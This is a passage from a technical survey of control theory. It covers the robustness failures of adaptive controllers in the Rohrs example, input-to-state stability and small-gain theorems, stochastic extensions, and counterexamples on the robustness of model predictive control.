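and suppose it should follow m' = -3m + 3r, where r is the command and m is the reference model's output. With the controller u = -ky + hr, the gains k = 1 and h = 1.5 give exactly this behaviour. The designer doesn't know the plant's coefficients, so the controller adjusts both gains using the tracking error e = y - m:

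k' = ye and h' = -re.

Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error, multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on. Let K = k - 1 and H = h - 1.5 be the errors in the gains. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

e' = -3e - 2Ky + 2Hr.

The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = e²/2 + K² + H², an energy-like measure of all three errors. Its derivative is

V' = -3e² - 2Kye + 2Hre + 2Kye - 2Hre = -3e².

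The unknown gain errors cancel, so V never increases and all three errors stay bounded. The integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/3, and e cannot change arbitrarily fast, so e tends to zero.

The proof doesn't show that k and h reach their ideal values, because V' contains no term that shrinks K or H. Under a constant command, every pair of gains with h = k + 1/2 produces the right steady output, and adaptation can stop at any of them.

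### Where the proof uses the plant's order

The terms cancel only because K and H act directly on e'. If the plant has an extra lag, such as a slow actuator, K and H affect e only through that lag. V' then contains products that do not cancel and may be positive.

The same condition can be stated in terms of phase. The gain errors reach e through the transfer function 2/(s + 3), whose phase lag never exceeds 90 degrees. Engineers call a stable transfer function positive real if its phase always stays within 90 degrees of zero. The adaptation rule is passive, so the passivity theorem guarantees stability at any adaptation speed if the rest of the loop is positive real.

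*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) points out that the stability proofs of the time all required a transfer function in the adaptive loop to be strictly positive real, which keeps its phase within 90 degrees of zero. To ensure this, the designer has to know the plant's relative degree, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. Real plants have lags that no model includes, and at high frequency those lags push the phase past 90 degrees.

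### The Rohrs example

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, had already reported the problem. Their test plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The first factor is the plant from the proof above, and the second is the part the designer left out. Its poles, at -15 ± 2j, are fast and well damped, and it hardly affects slow signals. The gains start at k = 0.65 and h = 1.14. If they stayed fixed, the loop would be stable for any k up to 17.0, or 26 times the starting value, so the neglected dynamics are harmless to a fixed controller. But they push the phase lag past 90 degrees at 4.1 radians per second and to 180 degrees at 16.1.

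Rohrs and colleagues simulated the adaptive loop with several commands and with disturbances added to the measured output:

| Command r | Disturbance d | Time plotted (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | about 70 | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | about 560 | unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | about 1,100 | unstable |

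The instability at 16.1 radians per second comes from a phase shift in the rest of the loop, which inverts a sine wave at that frequency and so makes the adaptation amplify the error it should correct. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the signal again. Suppose the signal contains c sin ωt and the error contains a sin ωt. Their product has a constant part ac/2, so the integral grows as (ac/2)t, and the second multiplication returns a sine wave of amplitude ac²t/2. The adaptation's gain at this frequency is therefore c²t/2, which grows without limit. The rest of the loop reduces the wave to about a sixteenth of its size, so instability begins when c²t/2 passes 16. For c = 1.85 this takes roughly ten seconds. In the simulation, the controller's gains were still at values that would have kept the loop stable if held constant.

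### Parameter drift

The last two rows of the table show parameter drift, a slow movement of the gains that the tracking error does not reveal. It is easiest to follow in the last row. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero and the tracking error equals the measured output z = y + d. The rule k' = ye becomes

k' = z².

A square is never negative, so k can only rise. At each value of k the loop settles to z = d/(1 + 2k), which gives

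k' = d²/(1 + 2k)².

The drift slows as k grows but never stops. Integrating from k = 0.65 to the stability limit of 17.0 gives a time to instability of about 800 seconds for d = 3, which is consistent with the simulation. With a disturbance of 0.3, instability would still occur, but it would take a hundred times as long, about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues also find that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output.

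As k rises, the output error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.09, so the controller seems to be improving until the loop becomes unstable. The failure requires both a disturbance and a model error. Without the neglected dynamics, the gain would still drift, but the first-order plant is stable for every positive k.

### The dispute over the example

In the 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". In the 1985 version, they described instability as likely and recommended a safety net, such as switching to a known stable backup controller.

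In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed the command signal. A constant command can determine only one combination of the two gains, so the gains can drift along a curve (here, the line h = k + 1/2). Åström argued that a sine wave, which determines both gains, avoids difficulty with the neglected dynamics if it is slow enough and large enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. His common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data". When the command isn't informative enough, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting, and several practical controllers already did some version of this.

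Rohrs and colleagues accepted that informative commands help, but noted that the sine waves that destabilized their loop also counted as informative by the usual measure. The excitation must be at low frequency and strong enough to overcome the disturbance. Even then, the model error the loop tolerates "may be extremely small". The designer also has no control over disturbances.

The two sides largely agreed on the mechanism. Åström conceded that one may question whether a designer can rely on a suitable command. The example shows that the stability proofs do not guarantee safety on a real plant. It is weaker evidence against the adaptive controllers then in use, because some stopped adapting when the data were poor, while the simulated controllers did not.

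### Repairs and their costs

A disturbance w acting on the plant, with |w| at most D, changes the derivative of the Lyapunov function to

V' = -3e² + ew.

V is certain to fall only while |e| exceeds D/3. Below that level, the gains can drift. Researchers in robust adaptive control developed several modifications to prevent this drift.

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small. The rule uses only the part of e that exceeds D/3. The proof shows that the gains stay bounded and |e| eventually falls to D/3 or approaches it. In the drift example, a dead zone of 0.3 would stop k at 4.5. The designer must know D in advance, and adaptation does not correct errors inside the dead zone even if the disturbance disappears.

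Leakage, or sigma-modification, pulls each gain towards zero:

k' = ye - σk and h' = -re - σh.

With d = 3 and σ = 0.01, the drift stops at k = 5.75. If σ is below about 0.0004, k still reaches 17. Leakage doesn't require a known bound on the disturbance, but it also pulls correct gains away from their correct values. For the first-order plant, the proof limits the long-run average of e² to

D²/9 + 2.17σ.

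The second term remains even without a disturbance, so this bound does not fall to the nominal value.

Projection keeps the gains within preset limits, for example k between 0 and 10. If the ideal gains lie within these limits, projection never increases V, and the σ term is absent. The designer must know limits that include suitable gains and exclude dangerous ones. Projection alone may not prevent the phase instability, because in that case the loop failed while the gains were still in a safe range.

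Normalisation addresses the neglected dynamics, whose effect grows with the signals in the loop and so has no fixed bound D. It divides each update by one plus the square of the signals' recent size, which bounds the model error's effect on the update. But adaptation is then slowest when the signals are large, which is often when a wrong gain does the most harm.

Persistent excitation means that the command continually provides enough information to determine every gain. Without disturbances or model error, the gain errors then decay exponentially. A loop with this exponential decay also tolerates some disturbance and some model error, but the controller may have to keep disturbing the plant with test signals to maintain the excitation.

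### The bounds these repairs restore

Theorems for the modified controllers typically bound the average of e² over a time T by

c₀/T + c₁(D² + μ²),

where μ measures the size of the neglected dynamics and must stay below some threshold. Leakage adds a term proportional to σ. The effect of the starting errors fades, and what remains scales with the disturbance and the model error. Input-to-state stability, the subject of the next section, expresses a similar idea as a bound on the state at every moment. An average allows occasional large errors.

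The constants and the threshold usually depend on the unknown plant, so these theorems seldom give an engineer a number comparable to a gain margin. Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, notes that gain and phase margins do not apply to nonlinear architectures such as adaptive control. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, states that practically meaningful margins remained an open problem long after the foundational work of the early 1980s. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure, without restricting the plant's starting state.

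## Input-to-state stability, 1989 to 2026

The adaptive controllers in the previous section had stability proofs that assumed no disturbance, and small disturbances could make them unstable. A nonlinear system with a fixed controller can fail in the same way. Take

x' = -x + xw.

The disturbance w multiplies the state, as the model error d did in the first section, but w can change with time. If w is zero, every deviation halves in 0.69 time units. Under the constant disturbance w = 2, the equation becomes x' = x, and every deviation doubles in 0.69 time units. The state then grows without limit from any non-zero start, so no function of the disturbance's size can bound it. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if such a bound exists.

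### Sontag's definition

Sontag proposed input-to-state stability in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (1989). He wanted to split a nonlinear plant into two stable parts, the counterpart of the coprime factors used in H-infinity control, and needed a notion of stability that suited nonlinear systems.

Let x' = f(x, w) with f(0, 0) = 0, so that zero is an equilibrium of the undisturbed system. The system is ISS if every solution exists for all time and satisfies

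|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|w|)

for every starting state, every bounded disturbance and every t ≥ 0. The same two functions β and γ must work in all cases.

The first term, β, bounds the effect of the starting state. At any fixed time, β is zero when |x(0)| is zero and increases with |x(0)|. For any fixed starting state, it decreases to zero over time. Control theorists call such functions class KL. The second term bounds the effect of the disturbance. Its gain γ is a class K function, meaning it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. For the scalar loop x' = -ax + w from the first section, β is e^(-at)|x(0)| and γ(r) is r/a.

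This bound implies several familiar properties. When w = 0, only β remains, so the state converges to zero from any starting point. Because β decays over time, a disturbed state ends up within γ(sup|w|) of zero. If the disturbance decays to zero, so does the state, because one can restart the bound at a later time, when the remaining disturbance is smaller. The first section's example, x' = -x + (x² + 1)w, lacks this last property.

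Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, explains why β and γ may be nonlinear. His principle is that a notion of stability should survive a nonlinear change of variables. Suppose someone records the state of x' = -x + w as z, where x = z³. The bound |x(t)| ≤ e^(-t)|x(0)| + sup|w| becomes

|z(t)| ≤ e^(-t/3)|z(0)| + (sup|w|)^(1/3).

The system is the same, but its gain is now a cube root. If the definition allowed only constant gains, the system would satisfy it in one set of variables but not in the other.

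### A Lyapunov function with a disturbance term

Most nonlinear equations have no explicit solution, so a proof of ISS usually relies on a Lyapunov function V. Here V lies between two increasing functions of the state's size, ψ₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ ψ₂(|x|), and satisfies

V' ≤ -α(V) + ξ(|w|).

The functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and α must be of class K∞ (class K and unbounded), and ξ must be of class K. Under the inequality, a disturbance can increase V only while V is small relative to the disturbance.

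This implies the ISS bound. Let W = sup|w| and define the level

c = α⁻¹(2ξ(W)).

If V is above c, then ξ(W) is less than half of α(V), so V' < -α(V)/2. V therefore falls until it reaches c, and it cannot rise above c afterwards. Let b(v, t) be the solution at time t of v' = -α(v)/2 with starting value v. Then

V(x(t)) ≤ max{b(V(x(0)), t), c}.

Converting V back into |x| gives

|x(t)| ≤ ψ₁⁻¹(b(ψ₂(|x(0)|), t)) + ψ₁⁻¹(α⁻¹(2ξ(W))).

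The first term is β and the second is γ. Because the state stays bounded, the solution exists for all time. The proof requires α to be unbounded, since otherwise 2ξ(W) could exceed every value of α and the level c would not exist.

The factor 2 can be replaced by any m > 1. A smaller m gives a smaller gain, but also a slower guaranteed decrease in V, at rate (1 - 1/m)α(V).

Sontag and Yuan Wang proved the converse in 1995. As Mironchenko (2024) states it, a system is ISS if and only if it has an infinitely differentiable ISS-Lyapunov function, provided that f satisfies a mild smoothness condition. Although this guarantees that V exists for such ISS systems, Mironchenko notes that there is no general method for finding V for a nonlinear system, and that a direct search rarely succeeds for a large one.

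### A margin that grows with the state

ISS is also equivalent to having a nonlinear stability margin. A system has margin ρ, where ρ is a class K∞ function, if it still returns to zero under every disturbance satisfying |w| ≤ ρ(|x|), with the same β for all of them. Within that bound, the disturbance may depend on the state in any way. Sontag and Wang define this property for general outputs in *Lyapunov Characterizations of Input to Output Stability*, and it coincides with ISS when the output is the whole state.

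One direction of the equivalence follows from the Lyapunov inequality. If ρ is small enough that ξ(|w|) never exceeds half of α(V), then V' ≤ -α(V)/2 and the state returns to zero. For the other direction, a converse theorem gives a V that decreases whenever |w| ≤ ρ(|x|), that is, whenever the state is large relative to the disturbance. The proof above used only this property of V.

For a system with one state, one can read the margin from the equation. The middle column below gives the smallest disturbance that can stop the state from returning when |x| = r.

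| System | Disturbance that stops the return | ISS |
|---|---|---|
| x' = -x + w | r | yes |
| x' = -x³ + w | r³ | yes |
| x' = -x + xw | 1 | no |
| x' = -arctan x + w | arctan r, always below 1.58 | no |
| x' = -x + (x² + 1)w | r/(r² + 1), at most 0.5 | no |

All five systems are stable without disturbances, and each tolerates some disturbance at every non-zero state. Only the first two have a margin that grows without limit. In the other three, a large enough disturbance can stop the state from shrinking at arbitrarily large values of r.

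Feedback can often restore the missing margin. Suppose w in the last row is an actuator error and a controller adds its own input u, so the equation becomes x' = -x + (x² + 1)(u + w). With u = -x, the state moves towards zero whenever |x| is at least |w|, so the loop is ISS with γ(r) = r. Sontag proved that such a redesign always exists if some smooth feedback stabilizes the undisturbed plant and the input enters its equation linearly. Measurement errors are harder to handle. Sontag's survey lists finding feedback that gives ISS with respect to them as one of the main open problems, and cites a counterexample by Randy Freeman for small sensor disturbances.

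A digital controller can use the margin to decide when to measure. Suppose the plant is x' = x + u with u = -2x, but the controller keeps using an old measurement that differs from the current state by e. Then x' = -x - 2e, and |x| falls at a rate of at least |x| - 2|e|. If the controller measures again whenever |e| reaches |x|/4, the state decays at no less than half its nominal rate. Solving the equation between measurements gives an interval of ln 1.2, or about 0.18 time units. Paulo Tabuada introduced this scheme for nonlinear systems in 2007. Mironchenko gives Tabuada's conditions on α and ξ, which ensure that the intervals between measurements cannot shrink to zero.

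### Graded but not proportional

The system x' = -x³ + w is ISS, and a constant disturbance moves its resting state to the cube root of w.

| Constant disturbance | Resting state | Resting state divided by disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The guarantee is graded, since the deviation goes to zero with the disturbance. But halving the deviation requires cutting the disturbance by a factor of eight, and no constant bounds the ratio in the last column. This is because the restoring force is x³, which is only 0.001 at x = 0.1. The weak force also makes recovery from small deviations slow. Without a disturbance, a deviation of 1 halves in 1.5 time units, but a deviation of 0.1 takes 150.

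The opposite can also happen. For x' = -x + w³/2, a constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the state by only 0.0005, while a disturbance of 10 moves it by 500.

The gain is linear for every stable linear system. For a nonlinear system, it is enough that the undisturbed state converges exponentially from every start and that f has bounded derivatives. There is then a Lyapunov function that behaves like |x|² and satisfies

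V' ≤ -c₁|x|² + c₂|x||w|

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. V decreases whenever |x| exceeds (c₂/c₁)|w|, which makes the gain proportional to |w|. The cube-root system fails the first condition because it converges too slowly. The system x' = -x + xw fails the second, because the derivative of xw with respect to w is x, which has no bound. If f is smooth and its linear approximation at the equilibrium is stable, the gain is still linear for small disturbances and small starting states.

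### How the gain relates to the H-infinity norm

The ISS gain relates the peak of the state to the peak of the disturbance, whereas the H-infinity norm relates their energies. For a linear system, either both are finite or neither is, but their values can differ. The lightly damped oscillator x'' + 0.2x' + x = w has an H-infinity norm of 5.0 from w to x and a peak-to-peak gain of 6.4.

For nonlinear systems, Sontag starts from the energy inequality that defines a finite H-infinity norm and applies nonlinear changes of variables, as in the example with z. The result is

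∫α(|x|) dt ≤ κ(|x(0)|) + ∫γ(|w|) dt,

with κ another function of the same kind. A system satisfies some inequality of this form if and only if it is ISS. He also reports a theorem of Grüne, Sontag and Wirth that goes the other way. If a system is ISS, suitable new variables for the state and the disturbance give it an energy gain of at most 1. The proof uses topology developed for the Poincaré conjecture and covers every number of states except four and five, which were open when Sontag wrote.

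A system with an energy gain of 1 in the new variables may still turn a disturbance of 0.001 into a deviation of 0.1 in the original variables, because the change of variables can stretch small deviations as much as necessary.

### The missing numbers

Sontag's framework, by design, requires only that a gain γ exist, whatever its value. Whether a system is ISS therefore doesn't depend on the choice of variables, but knowing that it is may be of little use to an engineer. A proof that some γ exists doesn't distinguish x' = -x + w from x' = -x⁹ + w. Both are ISS, but a disturbance of one billionth moves the state of the first by one billionth and the state of the second by 0.1.

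Another problem, which Grüne (2004) raises in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, is that the term γ(sup|w|) depends on the largest disturbance so far, even if it ended long ago. Restarting the bound after the disturbance ends shows that the state recovers, but not how fast. In Grüne's variant, input-to-state dynamical stability, the effect of each past disturbance fades at a stated rate. Every ISS system also has this property, with a gain that need be only slightly larger.

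For x' = -x³ + w, Grüne computes the gain (4r/3)^(1/3) and the rate v' = -v³/4 at which a past disturbance's effect on the bound fades. 100 time units after a disturbance of size 1 ends, the original ISS bound with this gain is still at least 1.10, while Grüne's bound has fallen to 0.14.

His version also gives an explicit formula for the margin. The system remains stable under any disturbance that stays below γ⁻¹(|x|). Here that bound is 3|x|³/4, three quarters of the true limit of |x|³. The bound is calculated from a known Lyapunov function, and how close it comes to the true limit depends on that function.

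### Connecting stable systems in series

Stability without disturbances does not survive even a one-way connection. Mironchenko gives the example

x₁' = -x₁ + x₁²x₂ and x₂' = -x₂.

Each equation is stable when the other state is zero. The state x₂ decays exponentially regardless of x₁, so x₁ receives a disturbance that fades. Yet if both states start at 2, x₁ reaches infinity after 0.35 time units. It reaches infinity in finite time whenever both starting values are positive and their product exceeds 2.

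If two systems are ISS, so is their series connection. Sontag proves this by matching their Lyapunov functions. If the state x₂ of the driving system can raise the driven system's function V₁ at a rate of at most θ(|x₂|), one can choose the driving system's function V₂ so that it falls at a rate of at least 2θ(|x₂|), apart from the effect of outside disturbances. The decrease then outweighs the increase in the sum V₁ + V₂.

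He applies the result to a satellite with jets that can apply torque about only two of its three axes. In scaled units the rotation rates satisfy x₁' = x₂x₃, x₂' = u₁ and x₃' = u₂. The feedback law is

u₁ = -x₁ - x₂ - x₂x₃ + v₁ and u₂ = -x₃ + x₁² + 2x₁x₂x₃ + v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are actuator errors. With z₂ = x₁ + x₂ and z₃ = x₃ - x₁², the loop becomes

x₁' = -x₁³ + z₂x₁² - z₃x₁ + z₂z₃, z₂' = -z₂ + v₁, z₃' = -z₃ + v₂.

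All three equations are ISS, the first because its cubic term outweighs the others when x₁ is large, so the satellite is ISS with respect to its actuator errors. The gain is again far from linear. A constant error v₂ = -0.0001 brings z₃ to -0.0001, and if z₂ is zero, the first equation becomes x₁' = x₁(0.0001 - x₁²). The satellite then keeps rotating about the axis without jets at a rate of 0.01, a hundred times the error.

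### The nonlinear small-gain theorem

When two systems form a feedback loop, the state of each acts as a disturbance on the other. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) gave a condition under which a loop of two ISS systems is ISS. Let γ₁ be the gain from the second state, x₂, to the first, x₁, and let γ₂ be the gain from x₁ to x₂. The condition is that γ₁(γ₂(r)) < r for every r > 0. This composition replaces the product of gains in the linear theorem because the ISS gains are functions.

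The proof is short if the bounds contain a maximum in place of a sum. Let X₁ and X₂ be the peaks of the two states up to some time, and let b₁ and b₂ bound the effects of the starting states. Then

X₁ ≤ max{b₁, γ₁(X₂)} and X₂ ≤ max{b₂, γ₂(X₁)}.

Inserting the second inequality into the first gives

X₁ ≤ max{b₁, γ₁(b₂), γ₁(γ₂(X₁))}.

The last entry is smaller than X₁, so it cannot be the largest of the three, and X₁ ≤ max{b₁, γ₁(b₂)}. The peaks are therefore bounded. Restarting the bounds at later times shows that the states also converge.

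With sums in the bounds, the condition must leave some room, because γ(a + b) can exceed γ(a) + γ(b). Jiang and colleagues require two class K∞ functions ρ₁ and ρ₂ such that

(id + ρ₁) ∘ γ₁ ∘ (id + ρ₂) ∘ γ₂(r) ≤ r,

where id leaves its argument unchanged and ∘ means composition. For constant gains g₁ and g₂, suitable functions exist exactly when g₁g₂ < 1.

Grüne illustrates the theorem with

x₁' = -x₁ + x₂³/2 and x₂' = -x₂³ + x₁.

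From the Lyapunov function |x| for each equation he obtains γ₁(r) = 2r³/3 and γ₂(r) = (4r/3)^(1/3). No constant gain covers either equation at all signal sizes, since γ₁ is too steep for large signals and γ₂ for small ones. The linear theorem therefore does not apply. But the composition is

γ₁(γ₂(r)) = (2/3)(4r/3) = 8r/9,

which is below r, so the loop is stable. The proof also yields numbers. If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 3, then x₁ never exceeds 18.

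The theorem can give the exact stability limit. If the coefficient 1/2 is replaced by k, the test succeeds with Grüne's gains for k below 9/16. Sharper gains, obtained by allowing slower convergence, extend this to every k below 1. At k = 1, every point with x₁ = x₂³ is an equilibrium, so the loop no longer returns to zero.

If the condition holds only for r above some threshold, the states still become small but may not reach zero. If it holds only below a threshold, the guarantee covers only small signals. Jiang and colleagues also show that, for some linear plants with disturbances, feedback can give the loop almost any gain function, though generally only outside a neighbourhood of zero. A designer who knows a bound on the gain of the unmodelled part can then give the rest of the loop a gain that satisfies the condition.

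### Networks

Sergey Dashkovskiy, Björn Rüffer and Fabian Wirth extended the small-gain theorem in 2007 to any finite number of systems. Their condition uses an operator Γ, built from the gains, that takes a list of signal sizes, one for each system, and returns bounds on the sizes of the signals they can cause. Roughly, the network is ISS if Γ, even with a small margin added to its outputs, never returns a list in which every entry is at least as large as before. If the influences on each system combine as a maximum, the condition reduces to checking that the composition of the gains around every closed path in the network, applied to any signal size r > 0, gives a value below r.

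When influences add up, a larger network needs weaker coupling to remain stable. Suppose each of N systems obeys x' = -x plus g times the sum of all the other states. The network is stable only if g is below 1/(N - 1), which is 1 for two systems and 0.01 for 101.

Mironchenko describes a 2023 result with Christoph Kawan and Majid Zamani for infinitely many systems, which model networks of large or unknown size. The result requires uniform bounds across all the systems, because otherwise each system could be stable while the margins shrank to zero along the network. The proof rescales the systems' Lyapunov functions and takes their least upper bound as a Lyapunov function for the whole network.

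### Weaker and stronger versions

Local ISS guarantees the ISS bound only if the starting state and the disturbance are below certain limits. The system x' = -x + (x² + 1)w is locally ISS. Under a constant w = 0.4, any state that starts between 0 and 2 settles at 0.5, and any state that starts above 2 escapes to infinity. For constant w above 0.5, every state escapes to infinity.

Practical ISS gives up convergence to the nominal value. Jiang and colleagues define it by adding a constant d to the right-hand side of the ISS bound. With d above zero the guarantee is not graded. Leakage in an adaptive controller leads to a bound of this type. (Input-to-state safety, a related property in the next section, bounds how far a disturbance can push the state out of a safe set.)

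Integral ISS gives up persistent disturbances. Its bound is

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|w(s)|) ds,

so a disturbance that never ends may drive the state to infinity, even if it is small. The opening example has this property. Its solution is x(t) = x(0)exp(-t + ∫w), from which

ln(1 + |x(t)|) ≤ ln(1 + e^(-t)|x(0)|) + ∫₀ᵗ |w(s)| ds.

The system x' = -arctan x + w is also integral ISS. But x' = -x + (x² + 1)w is not, because a disturbance of 1 that lasts 2.4 time units has a finite integral and still sends the state from zero to infinity. The Lyapunov test for integral ISS is the same as the one for ISS, except that α only has to be positive away from zero.

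Sontag describes a robot arm that turns and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm follows every constant reference position, but some bounded moving references excite a growing oscillation, so the arm is not ISS. It is, however, integral ISS, so references with limited total effect cannot produce such growth, which helps explain why the controller works in practice.

Incremental ISS adds a comparison between any two trajectories:

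|x(t) - y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) - y(0)|, t) + γ(sup|w₁ - w₂|),

where x and y are two solutions of the same system under disturbances w₁ and w₂. If zero is an equilibrium, choosing y = 0 and w₂ = 0 gives back ordinary ISS. The cube-root system satisfies the incremental bound with the gain (4r)^(1/3). The satellite does not. Under the error v₂ = -0.0001, two copies with x₁ starting just above and just below zero end up at 0.01 and -0.01, although they started almost together and had identical disturbances. Designers need incremental bounds when a model runs beside a plant and has to stay close to it, as in state estimation, and later research on learned models also uses them.

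### Systems driven by random noise

The ISS bound assumes that the disturbance has a finite peak. White noise has none. Let B be Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent, and consider

dx = -x dt + w dB,

where the constant w is now the intensity of the noise. The average of x² settles at w²/2, which falls to zero with w. But a single path eventually exceeds any level, so no bound holds for all time with certainty. Stochastic versions of ISS require only that, at any given time, the bound holds with probability at least 1 - ε.

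Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2026), in *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations*, a preprint, ask when stability survives small perturbations of such equations. They consider

dx = f(x, w)dt + g(x, w)dB,

where w stands for a disturbance or a model error. They assume that the nominal equation, with w = 0, is stable in probability. This means that a path starting near zero is likely to stay near it, and that every path converges to zero with probability one.

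Their most general result requires a Lyapunov function that is twice differentiable everywhere except possibly at zero. Stability in probability then holds under every perturbation smaller than some function δ(x), which is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere. The theorem proves that δ exists but does not give its size. Under stronger conditions, δ is at least proportional to |x| near zero.

It is still unknown whether stability in probability alone guarantees such a Lyapunov function. If the nominal equation contains no noise, the function always exists by the older theorem for ordinary differential equations. A stable deterministic system therefore remains stable in probability under sufficiently weak noise that vanishes at the equilibrium.

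The strongest result assumes that the average of |x|ᵖ decays exponentially for some p, and that f and g have bounded first and second derivatives. For p above 1, this decay persists under every perturbation of size up to d|x|, for some positive constant d. For dx = -x dt + sx dB, the average of x² changes at the exponential rate s² - 2, so it decays exactly when s is below √2, about 1.41. Single paths converge to zero with probability one for every s, so this loop has a threshold for mean-square stability but not for almost-sure stability.

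If p is at least 2, Moldenhauer and colleagues also obtain a proportional bound for perturbations that do not vanish at zero:

average of |x(t)|ᵖ ≤ A|x(0)|ᵖe^(-at) + B(sup|w|)ᵖ,

with positive constants A, B and a. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on |x(t)| that holds with probability 1 - ε and has the gain (B/ε)^(1/p). The step can be costly. In the first noise example, with B = 1/2, p = 2 and ε = 0.01, it gives a gain of 7.1, although the state's exact distribution puts it within 1.8w of zero 99 per cent of the time.

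Without exponential decay, ISS may require rescaling the disturbance as w = k(x)v, where k(x) is positive and may become small when |x| is large. The same rescaling makes the opening example ISS. With k(x) = 1/(1 + |x|), its disturbance term becomes xv/(1 + |x|), whose magnitude never exceeds |v|. The guarantee then applies to v rather than w, and a constant w = 2 still makes the original system diverge.

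Random noise also removes one of the main advantages of ISS, its guarantee of stability for systems connected in series. Moldenhauer and colleagues point to a counterexample, first given in discrete time, in which a stable system connected in series with a stochastically ISS system is not stable in probability. Because they cannot rely on the series-connection theorem to design a controller for two connected equations, they assume additional smoothness and a minimum rate of decrease near zero, and construct one Lyapunov function for the whole system.

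## Constraints, software and safe sets, 2004 to 2026

The systems in the previous section respond continuously to their state, so a slightly different state gives a slightly different next move. Many controllers do not, because they must respect a limit, such as a reactor's maximum temperature, or choose between discrete options, such as a gearbox's five gears or the branches of a program. Researchers have extended graded guarantees to such systems, with mixed success.

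### A controller that re-plans at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits by planning ahead. At each sampling time the controller measures the state and uses the model to find the sequence of N inputs that satisfies every limit at the lowest predicted cost, where N is the horizon. It applies the first input, discards the rest, and plans again at the next step. Designers often add a terminal constraint, which requires the planned state after N steps to reach the target or a small region around it. The lowest predicted cost then serves as a Lyapunov function, because each step taken removes that step's cost from the total.

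This proves nominal stability. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, showed that the same controller can fail under arbitrarily small disturbances. One of the group's examples has two states. Writing x⁺ for the state one step later and |x| for the distance from zero,

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 - u) and x₂⁺ = |x|u, with u between -1 and 1.

The controller plans over a horizon of two steps, minimizing the sum of |x|² over the steps, and each plan must end at zero. If x₁ is not zero, the only such plan applies u = 1, which moves the state to (0, |x|), and then u = 0. If x₁ is zero, the optimal plan applies u = 0 immediately. The controller therefore brings every state to zero in at most two steps.

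Now let a disturbance add a constant δ to x₁ at each step. The controller never finds x₁ at exactly zero, so it applies u = 1 every time. After k steps

x₂ = √(|x(0)|² + (k - 1)δ²).

The state never gets closer to the target than where it started, however small δ is. If the disturbance also adds δ to x₂, the state moves away by more than δ per step. With δ = 0.001, a state that starts at distance 1 from the target is more than 2 away within a thousand steps.

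The failure comes from a jump in the optimal cost, which is 2|x|² when x₁ is non-zero and |x|² when x₁ is zero. The nominal proof relies on the state landing on the line x₁ = 0, where the cost drops, and any δ prevents this. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, connects robustness to the existence of a continuous Lyapunov function, which this loop lacks.

A horizon of three repairs the example. The best first input becomes u = x₁²/(x₁² + |x|²), and the next state satisfies

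|x⁺|² = x₁²|x|²/(x₁² + |x|²) ≤ |x|²/2.

(When two plans cost the same, the controller takes the smaller input.) With a disturbance d added to the state at every step, it follows that

|x(k)| ≤ 0.71ᵏ|x(0)| + 3.4 sup|d|.

One more step of planning turns a loop with no robustness into an ISS loop with a linear gain.

Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) found in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* that state constraints can remove all robustness, as can short horizons with terminal constraints. A state constraint makes the feedback discontinuous when, for example, a vehicle must pass an obstacle on the left or the right. On some dividing line the two plans are equally good, and small measurement errors near it can make the controller switch sides at every step, so that the vehicle makes no progress around the obstacle. A controller with memory can avoid this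 by keeping its earlier choice until the alternative is better by a fixed amount.

### When nominal MPC is robust anyway

Linear MPC with a quadratic cost and linear constraints does not have this problem, as Grimm and colleagues also showed. For nonlinear plants, zero robustness requires a discontinuous controller, but a discontinuous controller may still be robust. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied the plant

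x₁⁺ = x₁ + u and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³

with a horizon of three, a terminal constraint at zero, and a cost that adds |x|² and u² at each step. From (3, 3), three inputs of -1 reach zero at a total cost of 31. From a point just below (3, 3), nothing close to that plan works. The inputs must be roughly -4, 5 and -4, and the cost is more than 7,000.

The loop is robust because a small disturbance cannot carry the state across the discontinuity in the cost while the state is still far from the target. The cost jumps at the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. After one nominal step, the state lies in the set from which two inputs can bring it to zero, and for positive x₁ this set begins at x₂ = x₁³/4. The two curves meet only at zero, where the jump also vanishes.

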